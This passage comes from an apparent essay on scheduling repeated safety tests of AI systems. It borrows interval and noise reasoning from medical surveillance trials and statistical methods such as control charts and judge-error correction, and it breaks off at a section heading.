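Audits also miss some problems. Brundage and colleagues expect their lightest audit to miss abilities that testers can bring out only with sophisticated methods, and anything the company deliberately hides. A second light audit a month later would probably miss the same things. The next level of audit can catch negligence and selective reporting of good results, but not problems in systems that the auditors did not sample. Repeating that audit can help if the auditors sample different systems each time.

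### When the harm comes all at once

The square-root rule treats harm as a steady loss that stops when someone finds the problem. Some AI harms, such as a serious cyberattack, would instead happen all at once, and finding the cause the next day would not undo them. In those cases, the schedule helps only if a test falls after the problem becomes detectable and before the harm occurs.

Let the harm be H and the window W. If the interval T is longer than W, a perfect test has a chance of W/T of falling inside the window, so the yearly cost is:

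c/T + λH(1 − W/T) = λH + (c − λHW)/T

If λHW is greater than c, the cost falls as the interval gets shorter, until T equals W. At that point a test falls inside every window, so testing more often only adds expense. If λHW is less than c, scheduled testing costs more than it saves at any interval.

If H is $50 million and λ and c are as before, λHW is $4.1 million for a window of 60 days, as in the Hugging Face case, and the developer should test every 60 days. For a window of three days, λHW is only $0.2 million, which is less than one test costs, so the developer should instead rely on testing before release or on continuous monitoring. Real windows vary in length, so the shift between these answers would be more gradual, but the square-root rule does not give a compromise between them.

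### When nobody knows the inputs

Misestimating λ or d by a factor of four does little damage, but the uncertainty about AI is much greater. Anthropic's accounts imply at least eight harmful changes to answer quality a year, while a flaw that enables serious misuse might arise once in ten years. The harm from an undetected problem could plausibly be anywhere from $5 million to $500 million a year. With these ranges and a $0.5 million test, the best interval ranges from six days to 17 months.

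When the probability of failure is unknown, Keller offers a minimax solution, which is to choose the schedule whose worst possible cost is lowest. This protects against a badly wrong guess about λ, but the developer still has to assign a cost to the harm.

The price also depends on whose losses count. If users and the public bear three quarters of the harm and the company considers only its own share, it will use a d of $12.5 million instead of $50 million and choose an interval of 146 days, twice as long as the best interval for everyone. The company's arithmetic would be correct, so an outsider who wants to challenge the schedule should first ask whose losses the company counted.

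### Limiting the risk instead of the cost

Another approach is for the developer to decide how large a chance of an undetected problem is acceptable, then find the longest interval between tests that keeps the chance within that limit. This avoids having to assign a value to harm.

*Inspection Policies* applies this to the standby generator. The hospital wants to test as rarely as it can while keeping the chance that the generator is broken when the power fails below a set limit. If problems begin at a rate of λ and every test is perfect, a hidden problem is present about λT/2 of the time. The 73-day schedule in the earlier example therefore leaves the system with a hidden problem about 5% of the time. To cut this to 1%, the developer would have to test every 15 days, at $12.5 million a year.

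Under this approach, the interval is inversely proportional to λ, not to its square root. If problems become four times as common, the interval must be a quarter as long. With a limit on risk, we don't need to know d, but a wrong estimate of λ matters more.

Lee and Zelen's threshold method for screening programmes is stricter about timing. It schedules each examination for when the chance that a person has an undetected disease reaches a chosen limit, so that the chance never exceeds it. People whose risk rises with age are examined at shorter and shorter intervals. In the AI example, the chance of an undetected problem is highest just before each test, so a 5% limit requires a test about every 37 days. Lee and Zelen also calculate a schedule's sensitivity, which is the share of all cases that its examinations find.

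A test that misses problems shortens the interval further. A clear result from a perfect test reduces the chance of a hidden problem to zero. If the chance was 5% and the test finds only half of all problems, a clear result reduces it to about 2.6%, and it returns to 5% after 18 days. This calculation again assumes the misses are random. If the test always misses a certain kind of problem, the chance of such a problem keeps rising however many clear results the developer gets.

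### How doctors set intervals for aneurysms

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery. It usually causes no symptoms, but it can burst, and bursting kills most patients. Surgeons commonly consider an operation once the bulge is 5.5 cm wide. Until then, doctors measure it with ultrasound at regular intervals, so they need to know how long they can wait between scans before the risk of it passing 5.5 cm or bursting becomes too high.

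Thompson, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the growth and rupture rates*, combined the records of 15,475 patients from 18 studies. A focus group helped them decide which risks were acceptable: a 10% chance of the aneurysm growing past 5.5 cm before the next scan, and a 1% chance of rupture. Their estimates for men were as follows.

| Diameter now | Average growth per year | Ruptures per 1,000 men per year | Time until a 10% chance of having passed 5.5 cm |
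|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 cm | 1.3 mm | 0.5 | 7.4 years |
| 3.5 cm | 1.9 mm | 0.9 | 5.0 years |
| 4.0 cm | 2.4 mm | 1.7 | 3.2 years |
| 4.5 cm | 3.0 mm | 3.2 | 1.8 years |
| 5.0 cm | 3.6 mm | 6.4 | 8 months |

At its average growth rate, a 5.0 cm aneurysm would take well over a year to reach 5.5 cm. The interval is only eight months because some aneurysms grow faster than average and ultrasound measurements are not exact. The 1% limit on rupture would have allowed longer intervals, nine years at 3.0 cm and 17 months at 5.0 cm, so the limit on growth determined the intervals.

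Thompson and colleagues concluded that men could safely wait several years between scans if their aneurysm measured 3.0 to 4.0 cm, about a year at 4.0 to 4.9 cm and six months at 5.0 to 5.4 cm. The British screening programme was scanning men every year up to 4.4 cm and every three months from 4.5 cm. The economic case for change was modest. Scanning the smaller aneurysms every two years instead of every year would have saved £2.57 for each man invited to screening, out of about £300. Scanning the larger ones every six months instead of every three would have saved £1.51, but a loss of life expectancy would have cancelled out nearly all the benefit.

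This is good evidence on growth, but weaker evidence on which schedule is best. Growth rates varied greatly between studies, and size, smoking and diabetes explained little of the variation. In a new group of men with 3.0 cm aneurysms, the 10% interval could plausibly range from five to 11 years. The economic model fitted the ten-year results of the main screening trial poorly, and nobody had compared different schedules directly.

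Later results from the British programme are reassuring about the shorter intervals. *Safety of Men With Small and Medium Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms Under Surveillance* reports that 31 men had a rupture while under surveillance between 2009 and 2017, and 29 of them died. An estimated 0.4% of men under surveillance had a rupture, and the yearly rupture rate was below 1% at every aneurysm size. These men followed the programme's own schedule, so the figures can't show whether the longer intervals would have been as safe.

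### An AI ability approaching a threshold

Some developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to add safeguards or hold back a release. These thresholds serve the same purpose as the 5.5 cm limit. An ability that reaches the threshold may not have caused harm, but the developer wants to know before it increases much further.

Suppose a developer keeps improving the model behind its product and measures a dangerous ability by the length of the tasks the model can complete. The latest version has reached a quarter of the threshold length, so two doublings remain. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, the recent pace in METR's data, the model should reach the threshold in 7.2 months. But a developer who waited that long to retest would have about an even chance of finding the model already past it.

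For a 10% chance, the developer must allow for two kinds of error. Let the measurement have a standard deviation (a typical error) of half a doubling, and let the speed of progress have one of 30%. If g is the number of doublings remaining and x the number expected before the next test, the longest acceptable wait satisfies:

g − x = 1.28 × √(0.5² + (0.3x)²)

The left side is the margin that should remain at the next test. The right side is 1.28 standard deviations, which a normally distributed error exceeds 10% of the time. Multiplying x by the doubling time gives the interval.

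| Latest result, as a share of the threshold | Doublings left | Interval if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Interval if it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 3 | 7.2 months | 12.9 months |
| One quarter | 2 | 4.4 months | 7.8 months |
| One half | 1 | 1.2 months | 2.2 months |
| About 70% | 0.5 | None | None |

As with aneurysms, the interval shrinks quickly near the threshold. In the last row, no interval is short enough, because there is already a 16% chance that the model has crossed the threshold and the test has understated its ability. Repeating the same kind of test more often can't fix this. The developer needs a more precise test, or should add the safeguards now.

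The assumed measurement error may be too small. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 doublings. With an error that large, even a model measured at half the threshold would have more than a 10% chance of actually being over it.

AI ability also grows less smoothly than an artery, because it increases mostly when the developer replaces the model. A new model could be more than one doubling ahead of the old one, so a result from last month gives little assurance about a model released today. The intervals in the table best suit a developer who makes frequent small updates or tests a model during training.

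The thresholds may need to differ between systems. Thompson and colleagues found that aneurysms ruptured almost four times as often in women as in men, and suggested that surgeons might be justified in operating on smaller aneurysms in women. Similarly, the same ability is more dangerous in an open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone can remove, than in one the developer can monitor and withdraw. A developer could set a lower threshold for the open-weight model, which would also mean testing it more often.

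## Make sure a repeated test can tell real change from noise

Two tests of an unchanged system rarely give the same result. If a model misbehaves in 2.1% of trials in May and 2.6% in June, it may have got worse, or the difference may be measurement error. Testing more often can make it harder to tell which, because a gradual change has less time to build up between tests while the measurement error stays the same size.

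If the error in one test score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ, because both scores contain error. Suppose a model's score falls by half a point a month and σ is 1.5 points. The decline then takes about four months to equal the typical error in the difference. A developer who compared scores from week to week would be reacting almost entirely to noise.

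### What doctors found when they measured the noise

Doctors commonly recheck the cholesterol of patients who take drugs to lower it. *Monitoring Cholesterol Levels* (Glasziou, Irwig and colleagues, 2008) investigated how much of the change between checks was real. It used data from the LIPID trial, in which 9,014 people with coronary heart disease in Australia and New Zealand took either the drug pravastatin or a placebo. One laboratory measured their cholesterol at the start, after six months, after a year, and then yearly up to five years.

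A single cholesterol reading had a standard deviation of about 0.40 mmol/L, or 7%, because of laboratory error and ordinary week-to-week fluctuation. Average cholesterol in the treated group rose by only about 0.03 mmol/L a year. Some patients' levels changed more, but the real changes took three to four years to become as large as the noise. The researchers then calculated what would happen to patients whose true level had settled at 4.5 mmol/L if the highest acceptable level was 5.0.

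| Time of the check | Patients truly above 5.0 | Correct high readings | False high readings | False readings per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5% | 0.87% | 14% | 16 |
| 3 years | 13% | 8.9% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 5 years | 21% | 15% | 13% | About 1 |

Glasziou and colleagues suggested that patients who take their pills reliably might need a check only every three to five years, and that doctors should repeat a high reading within a few weeks. They studied only one drug and acknowledged that doctors might not accept such long gaps for fear that patients would stop taking it.

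The evidence on bone scans is similar. *Value of routine monitoring of bone mineral density after starting bisphosphonate treatment* (Bell, Hayen and colleagues, 2009) analysed a trial that gave 6,459 women with low bone density either alendronate, a bone-strengthening drug, or a placebo. Over three years, the drug raised hip bone density by an average of 0.030 g/cm² compared with placebo, and an estimated 97.5% of women gained at least 0.019 g/cm². The standard deviation of the drug's effect between women was 0.006 g/cm², but measurements of the same woman varied by 0.012 g/cm².

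After one year, the average woman on the drug had gained only about 0.009 g/cm². The noise was large enough that roughly three women in ten would have appeared to lose bone, even though the drug almost always worked. A doctor might then change the treatment for no good reason, so Bell and colleagues advised against routine scans in the first three years.

*Management of postmenopausal osteoporosis*, a more recent review, notes that doctors commonly repeat the scan after three to five years and that some studies link monitoring with fewer fractures. That link may exist partly because patients who attend scans also take better care of themselves in other ways. A different measurement can sometimes answer a question sooner than repeating a noisy one. For example, the review recommends a blood test of bone turnover at three to six months to confirm that the patient is absorbing the drug.

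Both of those studies reanalysed drug trials. Trinchet, Chaffaut and colleagues (2011), in *Ultrasonographic surveillance of hepatocellular carcinoma in cirrhosis*, compared two surveillance intervals directly. They randomly assigned patients with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that can lead to cancer, to an ultrasound scan every three or six months at 43 centres in France and Belgium, and followed them for about four years on average.

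| | Every 3 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 640 | 638 |
| Patients with a suspicious spot | 192 | 166 |
| Share of spots no wider than 10 mm | 41% | 28% |
| Patients with confirmed liver cancer | 53 | 70 |
| Share of cancers no wider than 30 mm | 79% | 70% |

More frequent scanning left 139 patients with a spot that nobody confirmed as liver cancer, compared with 96 in the group scanned less often. Only 19% of the spots up to 10 mm wide proved to be cancer. The difference between the groups in the share of small cancers could easily be due to chance, and survival was about the same. Doctors often could not tell what a tiny spot was, so they watched it for months and lost the time they had gained by finding it early.

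The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because its design called for 158 small cancers and it found only 123 cancers of any size. Even so, the *Asia–Pacific clinical practice guidelines on the management of hepatocellular carcinoma* (2017) kept the six-month interval, citing a trial that compared three-month and six-month intervals and the 80 to 117 days these tumours take to double in size.

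### How noisy AI evaluations are

AI models choose their words partly at random, and when a model works through many steps, a small early difference can change the outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on three open-weight models that tried the same 500 programming tasks ten times in each of several set-ups, for 60,000 attempts in all. With nothing changed, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. On one task, two runs matched for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then phrased the next step slightly differently, and one failed while the other succeeded. The variation persisted even with the deliberate randomness turned off.

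The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this much variation, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point change, and 36 runs of each for a one-point change. The same formula gives about four runs of each version for a three-point fall, which is about the size of the one Anthropic traced to its length limit in Claude Code.

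These figures come from one set of programming tasks and from models well behind the frontier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the range is not universal and advises evaluators to measure their own. A developer can do this before the schedule starts by running the whole test several times on an unchanged system.

The computers that run a test also affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. Engineers changed only the computing resources, such as memory, and the model scored six points higher with no limit on them than with the strictest limit. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than three points unless the set-ups match. The engineers also noticed that scores seemed to vary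 with the time of day, but they had not measured this formally.

Scores can also change because evaluators correct or update the test. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Across 19 agents, the corrected version raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking. Terminal-Bench 4.0 later adjusted the time and memory allowed and dropped tasks that had become too easy. A developer who used the old version in spring and a corrected one in autumn could mistake the effect of the corrections for a large gain in ability. Running both versions on the same model when switching would show how much of the difference comes from the test.

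### How many trials a test needs

A small set of questions adds further error, because a different set would have given a different score. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics package for evaluations, complains that evaluators have largely reported such scores without error bars. The necessary calculation is short. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of trials and the developer wants to know if this rises to 3%. The number of trials needed on each test date is:

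n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. With rates of 2% and 3%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

With 500 trials on each date, the developer would have about a 17% chance of detecting the rise. A doubling from 2% to 4% is easier to detect and takes about 1,100 trials on each date. Rarer behaviour takes many more, about 39,000 for a rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. The developer can run fewer trials later by measuring the original version very thoroughly. If the 2% estimate is almost exact, each later date needs only about 1,750 trials.

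The formula assumes the trials are independent. Asking 100 questions 38 times each also gives 3,800 trials, but answers to the same question tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.1, those trials estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 800 different questions asked once each. Using the same questions on every date still helps detect change between dates, because the evaluator can compare answers question by question.

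A test that finds no failures also needs an error bar. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that ruling out a flaw in 5% or more of transcripts (records of a model's attempts) takes about 75 clean transcripts when checked by people who catch 80% of flaws, and about 120 when checked by software that catches half. By the same arithmetic, a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 trials, with 95% confidence, needs about 3,000 clean trials with a perfect checker and about 6,000 with one that catches half.

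### When another model marks the answers

People can't read thousands of answers on every test date, so developers often use another AI model as a judge. The result then depends on the judge's sensitivity to bad answers and on its specificity, the share of acceptable answers it correctly passes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows how errors of both kinds distort the result. For bad behaviour, the formula is:

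reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. If the true failure rate is 2%, the judge flags 3.6% of answers, and more than half of those are acceptable. If the true rate rises to 3%, it flags 4.3%. The measured rise is smaller than the true one, and the false positives add noise, so detecting the change takes about 9,800 trials instead of the 3,800 needed with an error-free judge.

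Replacing the judge can distort the results more. If the new judge has a specificity of 97%, the reported rate goes from 3.6% to 4.5% even though the model hasn't changed. That is a bigger jump than the real rise would have caused. The developer should therefore keep the same judge or have the new one also mark the stored answers from earlier dates.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction, which is the same formula turned around:

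true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To use this correction, the developer needs people to mark a sample of answers to measure the judge's errors. With a sample of 500 acceptable answers, the developer could measure a specificity of 98% only to within about 1.2 points, which is more than the one-point rise in question. This uncertainty affects the corrected rate on any one date much more than the change between dates, because the same judge makes the same kind of error each time.

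No correction can make up for a judge that misses nearly every fault. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges that check AI agents handling transactions. If a judge with a sensitivity of about 20% finds faults in 10% of cases, the true rate could be about 50%. If it finds none, the true rate could be almost anything, and only human checks can narrow it down.

### False alarms over a year

A 5% chance of a false alarm may be acceptable for one test, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows each time the test is repeated. If a developer runs 12 independent monthly tests on a model that never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A developer who tests for ten behaviours every month should expect about six false alarms a year.

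To cut the yearly chance of a false alarm for one behaviour to 5%, the developer would have to allow each monthly test only a 0.43% chance of one. Keeping 80% power would then take about 6,700 trials a month instead of 3,800. Repeating any positive test with fresh trials before acting on it, as Glasziou and colleagues suggested for cholesterol, needs fewer trials. Two false alarms in a row are unlikely, so the yearly chance of acting on one falls to about 3%. However, both tests would detect a real rise from 2% to 3% only 64% of the time.

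### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots all the results in order, with limits around their normal average, so the developer can compare each new result with all the earlier ones rather than only the previous one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, which explains the method for hospitals that use AI, distinguishes common-cause variation, the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which means something has changed. A result outside the limits is a reason to look for the cause.

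Many charts set the limits three standard deviations from the average. A stable process then goes above the upper limit only about once in 740 tests, but a small, lasting rise may also stay below it for a long time. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at detecting such a rise because it adds up small excesses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the rule for increases:

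new sum = max(0, old sum + x − μ − k)

Here x is the latest result, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for noise, often half a standard deviation. The sum can't fall below zero, so a run of good results doesn't hide a later problem. When the sum passes a threshold, h, the chart raises an alarm. A lower h gives earlier alarms, but more of them are false.

In the invented example below, a model normally misbehaves in 2.0% of trials. The developer runs about 1,200 trials a week, so the weekly rate has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The allowance is 0.2 points and the threshold is 2.0 points, or five standard deviations. The true rate rises to 2.7% in week 4.

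| Week | Result | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.9% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.8 |
| 6 | 3.0% | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2.5% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2.9% | 2.6 (alarm) |

No single week reaches 3.2%, the upper limit of an ordinary chart, but the sum passes its threshold on the fifth test after the rise. For a lasting rise of one standard deviation, an ordinary chart takes 44 tests on average to raise an alarm, and a CUSUM with these settings takes about ten. The CUSUM also has slightly fewer false alarms, about one in 930 tests. For a sudden jump of three standard deviations, both charts need only two or three tests on average, so the CUSUM is most useful for gradual problems.

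Frequent testing is less misleading with this method because each small test adds to the evidence instead of prompting its own decision. But changes in the judge or the test software add up just as changes in the model do. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) therefore proposes a CUSUM of how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on cases they audit. An alarm would prompt a review of both the judge and the system it grades.

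Researchers at ELTE, a university in Budapest, have adapted control charts to patients. Their method sets the time between visits and the alarm limits together to minimise the average cost. An AI developer could set test intervals and alarm limits the same way, since a weekly test with strict limits may cost no more overall than a monthly test with loose ones.

The Mayo Clinic already uses control charts to help monitor 17 radiology algorithms that it developed and released into practice, according to *State of the AI*. Staff and software check every day that the algorithms are running. Every week, the team uses the charts and other methods to review usage, failures and drift in the data, because some trends are hard to see from one day to the next. This shows that a hospital can fit the charts into its routine, but not that they have prevented harm.

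*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes monthly charts used to monitor software that predicts the results of blood cultures, which are tests for microbes in the blood. The charts covered 3,035 visits to an emergency department. The tool's accuracy apparently held steady, with every measure staying within its limits, but the patients changed. The share who went on to be admitted to hospital fell below its normal range. A developer could likewise chart who uses a model and what they ask, since a change in either may be the first sign that an old test no longer covers real use.

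## Check that finding a problem earlier would change the outcome

The square-root rule assumes that an undetected problem does harm every day until someone finds it. If nobody can do anything about the problem, or if acting now works no better than acting later, a shorter interval uses more resources without preventing any harm. Doctors long made the same assumption about follow-up after cancer treatment. Randomised trials have since tested it, and the results mostly don't support it.

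### Follow-up after bowel cancer surgery

Surgeons can often remove a bowel cancer completely, but it can return. *An Evidence-Based Guideline for Surveillance of Patients after Curative Treatment* (Kennedy, Zwaal and colleagues, 2022), which advises doctors in Ontario, reports that this happens within five years in about 20% to 30% of patients. A second operation can sometimes cure a recurrence, so hospitals call patients back for CT scans and for blood tests of CEA, a protein that many bowel tumours release.

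The early evidence favoured frequent testing. Renehan, Egger and colleagues (2005), in *Mechanisms of improved survival from intensive followup in colorectal cancer*, pooled six small trials with 1,679 patients in all. Of the patients followed intensively, 31% died, compared with 40% of the others (relative risk 0.76). The cancer came back about equally often in both groups, as expected, since a scan can't prevent a recurrence. But surgeons operated again on 9% of the intensively followed patients and only 4% of the others.

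Renehan and colleagues estimated that intensive follow-up had cut five-year mortality by 10 percentage points, but that cures from these repeat operations accounted for only two of those points. They suggested that frequent appointments might have given patients psychological support, encouraged healthier habits or let doctors treat other illnesses. If so, the extra scans were an expensive way to provide general care. Flaws in the trials may also have contributed to the estimated gain. Two trials assigned patients using open cards or random-number tables, which could have let staff foresee the next patient's group.

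*Effect of 3 to 5 Years of Scheduled CEA and CT Follow-up* (Primrose, Perera and colleagues, 2014) reports on FACS, one of the larger trials that followed. It randomly assigned 1,202 patients at 39 British hospitals to regular CEA tests, regular CT scans, both, or minimum follow-up with at most one scheduled scan. Regular testing roughly tripled the share of patients who had surgery meant to cure a recurrence, from 2.3% to between 6.6% and 8%. Yet 18.2% of patients in the three testing groups died, compared with 15.9% in the minimum group, a difference that could be due to chance. The investigators originally planned to make survival the main outcome, but in 2007 they switched to curative surgery because they could not recruit enough patients to measure an effect on survival.

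The COLOFOL trial is especially relevant to intervals because its two groups had the same tests and differed only in how often they had them. Patients had a CT scan and a CEA test either five times or twice in the three years after bowel cancer surgery. *More vs Less Frequent Follow-Up Testing and 10-Year Mortality* (Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and colleagues, 2024) followed 2,456 patients in Denmark and Sweden for up to ten years. Within ten years, 27.1% of the patients with five examinations had died, compared with 28.4% of those with two. Deaths from bowel cancer were almost equal, at 15.6% and 16.0%.

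Three analyses have also pooled the newer trials with the older ones. *Meta-analysis of colorectal cancer follow-up after potentially curative resection* (Mokhles, Macbeth and colleagues, 2016) includes FACS but predates COLOFOL's results. The other two appeared in 2019. One is *Intensive follow-up strategies after radical surgery for nonmetastatic colorectal cancer*, by Zhao, Yi and colleagues. The other is from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and Kennedy and colleagues summarise the results. All three give a hazard ratio, which compares death rates. A ratio of 0.91 means the death rate was 9% lower with more intensive follow-up.

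| Analysis | Patients in the survival comparison | Hazard ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokhles and colleagues | 3,325 | 0.98 | 0.87 to 1.11 |
| Cochrane review | 12,528 | 0.91 | 0.80 to 1.04 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 7,170 | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.97 |

In the trials that measured it, more intensive testing led doctors to diagnose recurrences a median of 10 months sooner, Mokhles and colleagues report. The Cochrane review found that it also led to about twice as many operations for recurrence. It is much less clear that it helped patients live longer.

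Zhao and colleagues disagree, and their result deserves some weight because they included COLOFOL and longer follow-up from FACS. But they also kept two older trials that Mokhles and colleagues had left out because of doubts about how those trials assigned patients. The puzzle from 2005 also reappears in their figures. They estimate that intensive follow-up prevents 34 deaths per 1,000 patients from all causes but only seven from bowel cancer, and the difference in cancer deaths could be due to chance. If earlier cancer treatment were saving these patients, most of the prevented deaths should be cancer deaths.

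They found a hazard ratio of 0.75 in trials with follow-up at least every three months, compared with 0.96 in trials with longer gaps. But this compares different trials, and those with short gaps probably include several of the small ones from the 1990s. COLOFOL is better evidence on frequency because it randomly assigned patients to different follow-up frequencies.

OncoDaily's *PRODIGE-13 Trial Results* describes another trial, reported in September 2025, in which researchers in France and Belgium assigned 2,009 patients to more or less intensive imaging, with or without CEA tests. Five-year survival in the four groups ranged from 79.5% to 84.1%, and the differences could be due to chance. The group with the least testing had the lowest survival, but the group with the most testing had only the third-highest.

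Guideline writers have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. Kennedy and colleagues recommend CT scans one and three years after colon cancer surgery, or a single scan at 18 months, and make CEA tests optional for patients who have scans. They cite an estimate that CEA tests on 1,000 people find 14 recurrences, miss six and lead to unnecessary investigation of 118 people. According to OncoDaily, American guidelines still recommend a CT scan every six to 12 months for up to five years, plus regular CEA tests.

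### Barrett's oesophagus and lung cancer

Doctors had been inspecting patients with Barrett's oesophagus for decades before anyone tested the practice in a randomised trial. *Surveillance Endoscopy in Barrett's Esophagus* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the results of that trial, BOSS, which recruited 3,453 patients at 109 British centres. Half the patients were assigned to have an endoscopy (an inspection with a camera) every two years, and the others could have one if they developed symptoms. After a median of nearly 13 years, 19.2% of the surveillance group and 20.7% of the other group had died (hazard ratio 0.95, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.10).

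Zhou argues that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. In the group without scheduled endoscopies, 59% of patients had at least one anyway. The cancer was also much rarer than expected. When the researchers planned the trial, doctors thought about 1% of these patients developed cancer each year, but newer estimates are about 0.2%. The trial found 71 cancers in 39,512 patient-years, which is consistent with the lower rate.

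Total deaths were therefore a poor measure of whether surveillance worked. Only 1.1% of the patients without scheduled endoscopies died of oesophageal cancer. Even if surveillance had prevented all of those deaths, the overall death rate would have fallen only from 20.7% to about 19.6%, a change too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably. Deaths from oesophageal cancer are a more direct measure. There were 22 in the surveillance group and 19 in the other group, which gives no sign of a benefit, but with so few deaths the true effect could be anything from a fall of more than a third to a doubling.

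Specialists disagree about what to do next. Zhou plans to keep examining most such patients every three years. Moral‐Villarejo and Ortiz‐Fernandez‐Sordo (2026), in *Rethinking Barrett's Surveillance When Surveillance Is Most Questioned*, observe that doctors now question the practice more than at any time in the past decade. They point to a Dutch study that supports less frequent checks for low-risk patients.

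The French trial IFCT-0302 compared two kinds of follow-up for 1,775 patients after lung cancer surgery. Both groups had clinic visits and chest X-rays on the same dates, and one group also had CT scans and a camera inspection of the airways. According to The ASCO Post's *Adding CT to X-Ray for Follow-up of Completely Resected NSCLC*, doctors found recurrences in 32.6% of the CT group and 27.7% of the X-ray group, but five-year survival was about the same, at 65.8% with CT and 66.8% without. Median survival was longer in the CT group, at 10.3 years against 8.5, but the hazard ratio over the whole trial was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.10. The investigators still favoured CT because it found more early recurrences and new tumours that surgeons might be able to cure.

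### Why more testing can find more and save no one

Lead-time bias can make useless testing look effective. If a scan finds a man's cancer ten months before symptoms would have appeared but treatment doesn't help, he may live for 34 months after diagnosis instead of 24 but still die on the same day. In randomised trials, researchers avoid this bias by measuring survival from the day they assign each patient to a group.

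A developer would make the same mistake by measuring success as the time between finding a flaw and the first harm from it. More frequent tests would lengthen that time even if the harm still came on the same day.

Length bias arises because scheduled tests catch slow disease more easily than fast disease. Suppose two kinds of tumour are equally common, and a scan can detect the slow kind for four years before it causes symptoms but the fast kind for only six months. Perfect yearly scans would find every slow tumour but only half of the fast ones, so two thirds of the tumours they found would be slow. Patients whose tumours were found by scans would live longer on average than the others, even if no treatment worked. In the extreme case, called overdiagnosis, a scan finds a tumour that would never have caused symptoms.

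AI tests have the same bias. If half of all faults stay hidden for three months and half do their damage within three days, a perfect monthly test finds all of the slow faults and about a tenth of the fast ones. About 91% of the faults it finds will be slow. A long list of catches may therefore be weak evidence that the test finds fast faults.

Neither bias explains why patients in the randomised trials gained so little. One likely reason is that early treatment sometimes works no better than late treatment, which a trial in ovarian cancer tested. The level of CA125, a protein in the blood, often rises several months before a relapse causes symptoms. In *Early versus delayed treatment of relapsed ovarian cancer*, Rustin, van der Burg and colleagues (2010) measured CA125 every three months in women in remission but hid the results from the women and their doctors. They randomly assigned 529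 women whose level rose above twice the normal limit either to start chemotherapy within 28 days of the test or to wait until the relapse became apparent.

Median survival was 25.7 months with early treatment and 27.1 months with delayed treatment (hazard ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.20). Every woman had the same blood tests, so the trial measured only the effect of acting on the results early. The tests gave an earlier warning, but starting the available chemotherapy sooner did not improve survival.

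Newer tests can detect fragments of tumour DNA in the blood before a scan shows anything. *Post-adjuvant chemotherapy in ctDNA-positive patients with resected colorectal cancer*, by Bando, Watanabe and colleagues, reports the results of ALTAIR, a trial in Japan and Taiwan. In the trial, 243 bowel cancer patients who had these fragments but clear scans were given either chemotherapy tablets or a placebo for six months. After six months, 70.5% of the treated patients and 45.5% of the placebo group were alive without a relapse. After two years, the figures were 16.9% and 14.5%. The drug seems to have postponed many relapses without preventing them, and the overall difference between the groups could be due to chance. Too few patients have died so far to compare survival.

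Treatment can also cause harm. In ALTAIR, 73% of the treated patients had severe blood-related side effects, compared with 3.3% on placebo. Coleman notes in *Early Detection and Treatment of Ovarian Cancer Improves Outcome* that quality of life worsened sooner among women in the ovarian trial who started treatment early. These women had chemotherapy during months when they would otherwise have felt well.

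Frequent testing also tends to lead to more treatment. Chen, Basak and colleagues (2024), in *Posttreatment surveillance intensity and overall survival in prostate cancer survivors (AFT-30)*, studied the records of 10,147 American men who had been treated for prostate cancer. Among those who had surgery, 20.1% of the men given three or more blood tests in the first year went on to have further cancer treatment, compared with 12.8% of the men given one or none. Survival was similar. This was not a randomised trial, and doctors may have tested the men at greatest risk more often, which could explain some of the extra treatment and hide a benefit of frequent testing.

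### Where earlier detection saved lives

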